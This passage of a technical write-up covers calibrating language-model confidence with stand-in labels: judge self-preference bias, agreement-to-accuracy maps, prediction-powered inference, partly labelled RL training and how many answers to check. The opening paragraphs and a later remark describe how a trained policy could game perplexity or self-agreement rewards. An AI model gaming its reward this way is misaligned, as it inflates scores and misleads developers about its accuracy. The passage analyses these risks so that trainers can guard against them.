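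Cross-model perplexity averages over tokens, which would give the policy another way to cheat. Suppose a wrong year has a probability of 0.02, for a perplexity of 50. If the policy adds nine predictable words with probabilities of 0.95 each, the perplexity falls to about 1.5. The trainer could prevent this by scoring only the year. Kim and Kang's experiments showed that token probability also depends on the text before the answer, so the policy could learn to write an introduction that raises the probability of its answer. Scoring the answer directly after the question would prevent this.

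A checker that judges answers instead of writing its own has a related weakness. Kim and colleagues used each judge's own answers as the answer key and found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked shared mistakes as correct, and underrated more accurate models. Goel and colleagues had judges assess free-text answers and found that they favoured models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which was more accurate. A policy trained on such a judge's scores would be rewarded for becoming more like the judge.

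Choosing a less similar checker often means choosing a weaker one. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier judges and small open models made largely different mistakes, with an error correlation of 0.07, but the open models were right 66% of the time. Their averages let us roughly calculate what each kind of checker would add to a judge that is right 92% of the time.

| Checker | How often they agree | First judge right when they agree | First judge right when they differ |
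|---|---|---|---|
| 92% accurate, correlation 0.56 | 94% | 95% | 50% |
| 66% accurate, correlation 0.07 | 65% | 94% | 87% |
| 92% accurate, independent | 85% | 99% | 50% |

The weak checker's mistakes are nearly independent, but it flags so many answers that a flag is little evidence of an error. The strong checker flags few answers, and half of its flags are correct. Both perform far worse than the strong, independent checker in the last row, and the measurements above suggest that such a checker is hard to find.

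The probability a jury gives to the policy's answer could serve as a fractional label. These probabilities would first need correcting, since they are close to 100% even for many wrong answers. The policy should not be a juror, because it could raise its own reliability by imitating the others. Running nine models for every training question would also add to the compute required.

It is unclear whether anyone has trained a policy's stated confidence on disagreement between different models. Gorbett and Jana used their scores only to detect errors and choose which questions to pass to the stronger model, and Rozza and colleagues used the jury only to combine answers. LoVeC trained confidence on GPT-4o's verdicts, but GPT-4o checked each sentence against evidence and didn't have to rely on its own training.

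Goel and colleagues provide the closest evidence, from ordinary fine-tuning without a calibration term. They trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models of 1 to 3 billion parameters that had already learned the task. Across 15 language tasks, the larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, compared with 79.2% for the smaller models and 86.3% for the larger models when trained on true labels. The larger models gained more on tasks where their initial answers differed more from the smaller models' answers.

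## Combining a stand-in with a small labelled set

A developer without an answer key can pay experts to mark a few hundred answers, or the individual claims in longer responses. These labels cover only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of rollouts in a training run, but they are enough to measure how often a stand-in label is right. The developer can then correct the stand-in, or train on true labels where they exist and on the stand-in everywhere else.

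### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose a model answers 400 questions ten times each, and experts grade its most common answer to each question. The last two columns show two standard corrections.

| Agreement | Answers checked | Correct | Accuracy | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 120 | 96 | 80% | 76% | 78% |
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 70% | 80 | 44 | 55% | 58% | 52% |
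| 50% | 60 | 24 | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| 30% | 40 | 10 | 25% | 42% | 29% |

Answers with 90% agreement are right only 70% of the time. If the developer used agreement directly as the confidence, the calibration error (ECE) would be 0.16, all of it from overconfidence. The developer can correct this by fitting a map that turns each level of agreement into a realistic probability. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) compares three common ways to do this.

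Temperature scaling replaces the agreement c with σ(logit(c)/T), where logit(c) = log(c/(1 − c)) and σ converts the result back into a probability. With T = 2.6, 90% becomes 70%, but no value of T changes 50%, because its logit is 0. Platt scaling adds a second parameter, giving σ(a · logit(c) + b). With a = 0.57 and b = −0.41, the formula matches the table's 90% and 50% rows, though a real fit would use all 400 answers. The logit of 100% is infinite, so both formulas would leave unanimous answers at 100%. The table avoids this by entering them as 95%.

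Isotonic regression fits the best step function that never decreases. Here it would reproduce the accuracy column because accuracy already rises with agreement. If the 50% row had an accuracy of 60%, higher than the row above it, it would merge the two rows and give both an accuracy of 57%.

None of these maps can separate right from wrong answers that have the same agreement. The 70 right and 30 wrong answers in the 90% row all receive 70%. The AUROC of the 400 answers is 0.71 before and after correction, because a strictly increasing map doesn't change their order. *Provable Limits* fitted Platt maps for 22 combinations of model and task, and all of them were strictly increasing.

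Separating those answers requires more information, such as the topic. Suppose half of the answers in the 90% row are about geography, with 45 of 50 right, and half are about medieval history, with 25 of 50 right. A separate map for each topic would then give 90% and 50%. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) proposes this kind of local Platt scaling, with a separate map for each cluster of similar cases. However, every cluster needs its own labels.

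Fitting a single map takes few labels. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested temperature scaling and isotonic regression on answer-token probabilities, using open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of mathematical word problems. On GSMHard, the hardest set, Llama-3.1-8B was right 35% of the time, and isotonic regression reduced its calibration error from 0.62 to 0.06. As few as 50 labelled answers greatly improved calibration on every set. They did not test agreement between samples, but both methods can be applied to it.

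A trainer could use the corrected figure as a fractional label, so the calibration term trains the policy to state 70% where agreement is 90%. (If a stand-in marks answers right or wrong at fixed error rates, the trainer can estimate those rates from the checked answers and correct for them, much as *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) does for correctness rewards.) But correction doesn't change which of two answers has the higher label. If the reward also rises with the label, the policy can still increase its reward by agreeing with itself more often.

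### Correcting an average

Sometimes the developer only wants to know how accurate the model is overall. Prediction-powered inference answers this by combining many stand-in labels with a few true ones. The estimate is

λ · (1/U) Σ gⱼ + (1/L) Σ (cᵢ − λ · gᵢ)

The first sum runs over U unchecked answers and the second over L checked ones. For each answer, g is the stand-in's value and c is the correctness label. The weight λ sets how much the estimate relies on the stand-in.

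The 400 checked answers in the table have an average agreement of 0.77 and an accuracy of 0.61. If the model also gives 20,000 unchecked answers with an average agreement of 0.78, the estimated accuracy with λ = 1 is 0.78 + (0.61 − 0.77) = 0.62. Without the correction, the estimate would be 0.78.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the stand-in is biased. If agreement were 10 points higher on every answer, both averages of g would rise equally and the increases would cancel. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) also tried using predictions without the correction, and the intervals missed the true value in every application it tested.

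How much the stand-in helps depends on its correlation ρ with correctness. With many unchecked answers and the best λ, L labels combined with the stand-in are worth L/(1 − ρ²) labels used alone. In the table, ρ is 0.37, so 400 labels are worth about 465. At ρ = 0.8 they would be worth about 1,100. If the stand-in is useless, the best λ is 0 and the estimate uses only the labels. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) describes the tuned version, PPI++, as a continuum between these two extremes.

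The formula can't correct the agreement value for an individual answer. In the 90% row, the correctness label is 0.1 above the agreement value for a right answer and 0.9 below it for a wrong one. The average difference across the row is −0.2, which matches neither. To correct the value for one answer, the developer would already have to know whether that answer was right.

A training update is also an average over the rollouts in a batch, so a trainer could in principle correct the update the same way. The main experiments with partly labelled training instead use the true labels to filter or improve the stand-in.

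### Training with some true labels

The simplest mixture scores a rollout against the stored answer if there is one, and against the majority vote if there isn't. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *TraPO* on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled mathematics questions. Adding the unlabelled questions did not improve average accuracy on six test sets, which was 39.2%, compared with 39.4% for training on the labelled questions alone.

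On every pass through the data, the paper's method, also called TraPO, records the share of each question's rollouts that match the stored answer or the vote. This share is the question's pass rate. TraPO trains on an unlabelled question only if its pass rate has changed in much the same way as the average for labelled questions. This raised accuracy to 42.6%. With 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled questions, TraPO reached 45.6%, compared with 45.5% for training on 45,000 labelled questions. It did slightly worse on AIME 2024 and AMC, contrary to the abstract's claim of a better result on all benchmarks.

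Later methods use the labels in other ways:

- Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoMin*, compare the model's internal activations at the end of each rollout with those of right and wrong labelled rollouts. They keep a majority vote if the rollouts behind it resemble right ones and the others resemble wrong ones.
- Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, choose which questions to label while training is under way. Their method, CARE, keeps votes that are probably right, buys labels for some of the doubtful questions and drops the rest.
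- Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MemReward*, train a small network on labelled rollouts. It predicts whether a new rollout is right, partly from similar labelled questions.

The table shows average accuracy. The rows differ in models and training questions, and some also in test sets, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Model | Questions with true labels | Plain stand-in for the rest | Stand-in improved with labels | True labels for all |
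|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25% | 39.2% | 42.6% | 43.1% |
| GeoMin | Qwen3-8B-Base | 10% | 43.2% | 47.9% | 46.7% |
| CARE | Qwen3-4B-Base | 20% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| MemReward | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 20% | 72.6% | 77.0% | 79.1% |

(The plain stand-in is the majority vote, except in the last row, where it consists of the answers the policy was most confident in.)

Adding a plain stand-in for the missing labels can give worse results than training on the labelled questions alone. In the MemReward experiments, training on only the labelled 20% gave 75.7%, three points more than adding the confident answers did. Wang and colleagues found that several simpler ways of choosing questions to label worked better when the trainer discarded the unlabelled questions than when it scored them by vote.

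Without the unlabelled questions, GeoMin's accuracy fell by only 1.7 points, to about 46.2%. It therefore nearly matched full labelling with a tenth of the labels and no stand-in, which makes its lead with the stand-in less surprising. GeoMin's training gives extra weight to labelled questions whose right and wrong rollouts look alike, and this may explain much of the result.

A judge model can also supply the stand-in. Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, combined true labels with a judge model's scores on unlabelled questions and reported gains of 5 to 10 percentage points on several reasoning tasks. They found that the true labels helped stabilize training on the judge's scores. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) used a small classifier, trained on a few labelled examples, to select reasoning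 for supervised fine-tuning, and reached accuracy similar to that from 10 to 15 times as many labels.

These methods are all designed to improve accuracy, and none of their rewards has a calibration term. To keep the stand-in's bias out of the stated confidence, a trainer could use the stand-in only to score answers and compute the calibration term only on rollouts with true labels.

### Why the map expires

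The relation between agreement and accuracy is specific to one model at one time. Suppose the model in the first table trains on its own majority votes until every majority answer is unanimous, without any majority changing. All 400 answers would then have 100% agreement and 61% of them would be right, but the old map from agreement to accuracy would still put their accuracy at 80%.

Wang and colleagues saw this kind of decline when they trained Qwen3 models on majority votes. The votes became steadily less accurate, and then the model's performance collapsed. Both CARE and GeoMin therefore keep updating their estimates with labelled rollouts from the current policy.

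MemReward is a partial counterexample. Luo and colleagues froze their reward predictor before training, and its accuracy stayed between 74.9% and 77.3% over 410 training steps. A predictor trained on true labels may degrade less than agreement because the policy can't change it by repeating answers. But steady accuracy doesn't guarantee steady calibration, since errors could move from one kind of answer to another without changing the total.

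New topics cause the same problem without any training. Ma and colleagues found that an isotonic map fitted to Llama-3.1-8B's answers on GSMHard raised its calibration error on GSM8K, an easier set, by 0.19. A map fitted on GSM8K lowered the error on GSMHard by 0.21, but only to about 0.41. Moving a map between models could be worse. A map fitted to Qwen3-4B's answers on GSM8K raised Llama's error on the same questions by 0.46.

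Developers therefore need new labels for current outputs, on the topics users ask about. These labels are expensive for open-ended text. An expert's verdict on a biography applies only to that biography, so each update of the map requires new expert work.

### How many answers to check

To find out whether a map still works, the developer can check answers in one confidence bin. Suppose the answers in the bin have a stated confidence q and a true accuracy p. A standard approximation for the number of checks is

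n ≈ (1.96 · √(q(1 − q)) + 0.84 · √(p(1 − p)))² / (q − p)²

For answers marked 90%, a developer needs about 24 checks to detect a true accuracy of 70%, 86 to detect 80%, and 316 to detect 85%. These numbers give an 80% chance of detecting the gap between confidence and accuracy, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if no gap exists. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of checks needed. For any confidence level, 2/d² checks are enough to detect a gap of d, which means 200 checks for a gap of 10 percentage points and 800 for 5.

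These numbers apply to a single bin. A developer who tests ten well-calibrated bins this way has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The map is also uncertain. With 100 checked answers in the 90% row, the 95% margin of error around the 70% accuracy is about 9 points.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for using predictions to reduce the number of true labels needed. Agreement can't reduce that number within a single agreement bin, because every answer there has the same agreement value. A second signal that varies within the bin, such as a judge's score, could reduce it.

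### Which answers to check

Labelling the questions a model is unsure of may not help any more than labelling random ones. With Qwen3-4B-Base, Wang and colleagues reached 31.5% accuracy when they labelled the questions with the most varied answers and 32.2% when they chose questions at random. With the 8-billion-parameter version, choosing the questions with the most varied answers did slightly better than choosing at random.

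A true label is most useful for training the answers when it would change the update most. Suppose five of eight rollouts give the same wrong answer and three give the right one. A majority vote would reward the wrong answer, and a true label would reverse that update. If all eight rollouts give the same wrong answer, they earn equal correctness rewards whether the label comes from the vote or is the true one, so the true label doesn't change the update.

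A calibration term makes unanimous answers worth checking. The eight rollouts may state different confidences, and if their shared answer is wrong, the vote rewards the highest confidence while a true label rewards the lowest. Checking unanimous answers is also the main way to discover self-consistent errors. A developer who checks only doubtful answers would never see the 24 wrong answers in the top row of the first table.

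The same applies when several signals agree, for example when the samples are unanimous, a second model gives the same answer and the reward model scores it highly. Suppose the signals agree on 10,000 answers and conflict on 2,000. The developer checks 100 from the first group and finds 5 wrong, then checks 300 from the second and finds 120 wrong. That gives an estimated 500 errors in the first group and 800 in the second, so more than a third of the estimated errors are among answers on which the signals agree.

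Each group has to count in proportion to its real size. In this example, 31% of the checked answers are wrong, but the estimated error rate for all 12,000 is 11%. Ma and colleagues suggest including extra wrong answers when fitting a map, because a small random sample from an easy dataset may contain few confident errors. Without weights to undo the oversampling, the map would make the model underconfident.

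If 100 randomly chosen answers from the safe group contained no errors, the group's true error rate could still be about 3%. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 checks without an error.
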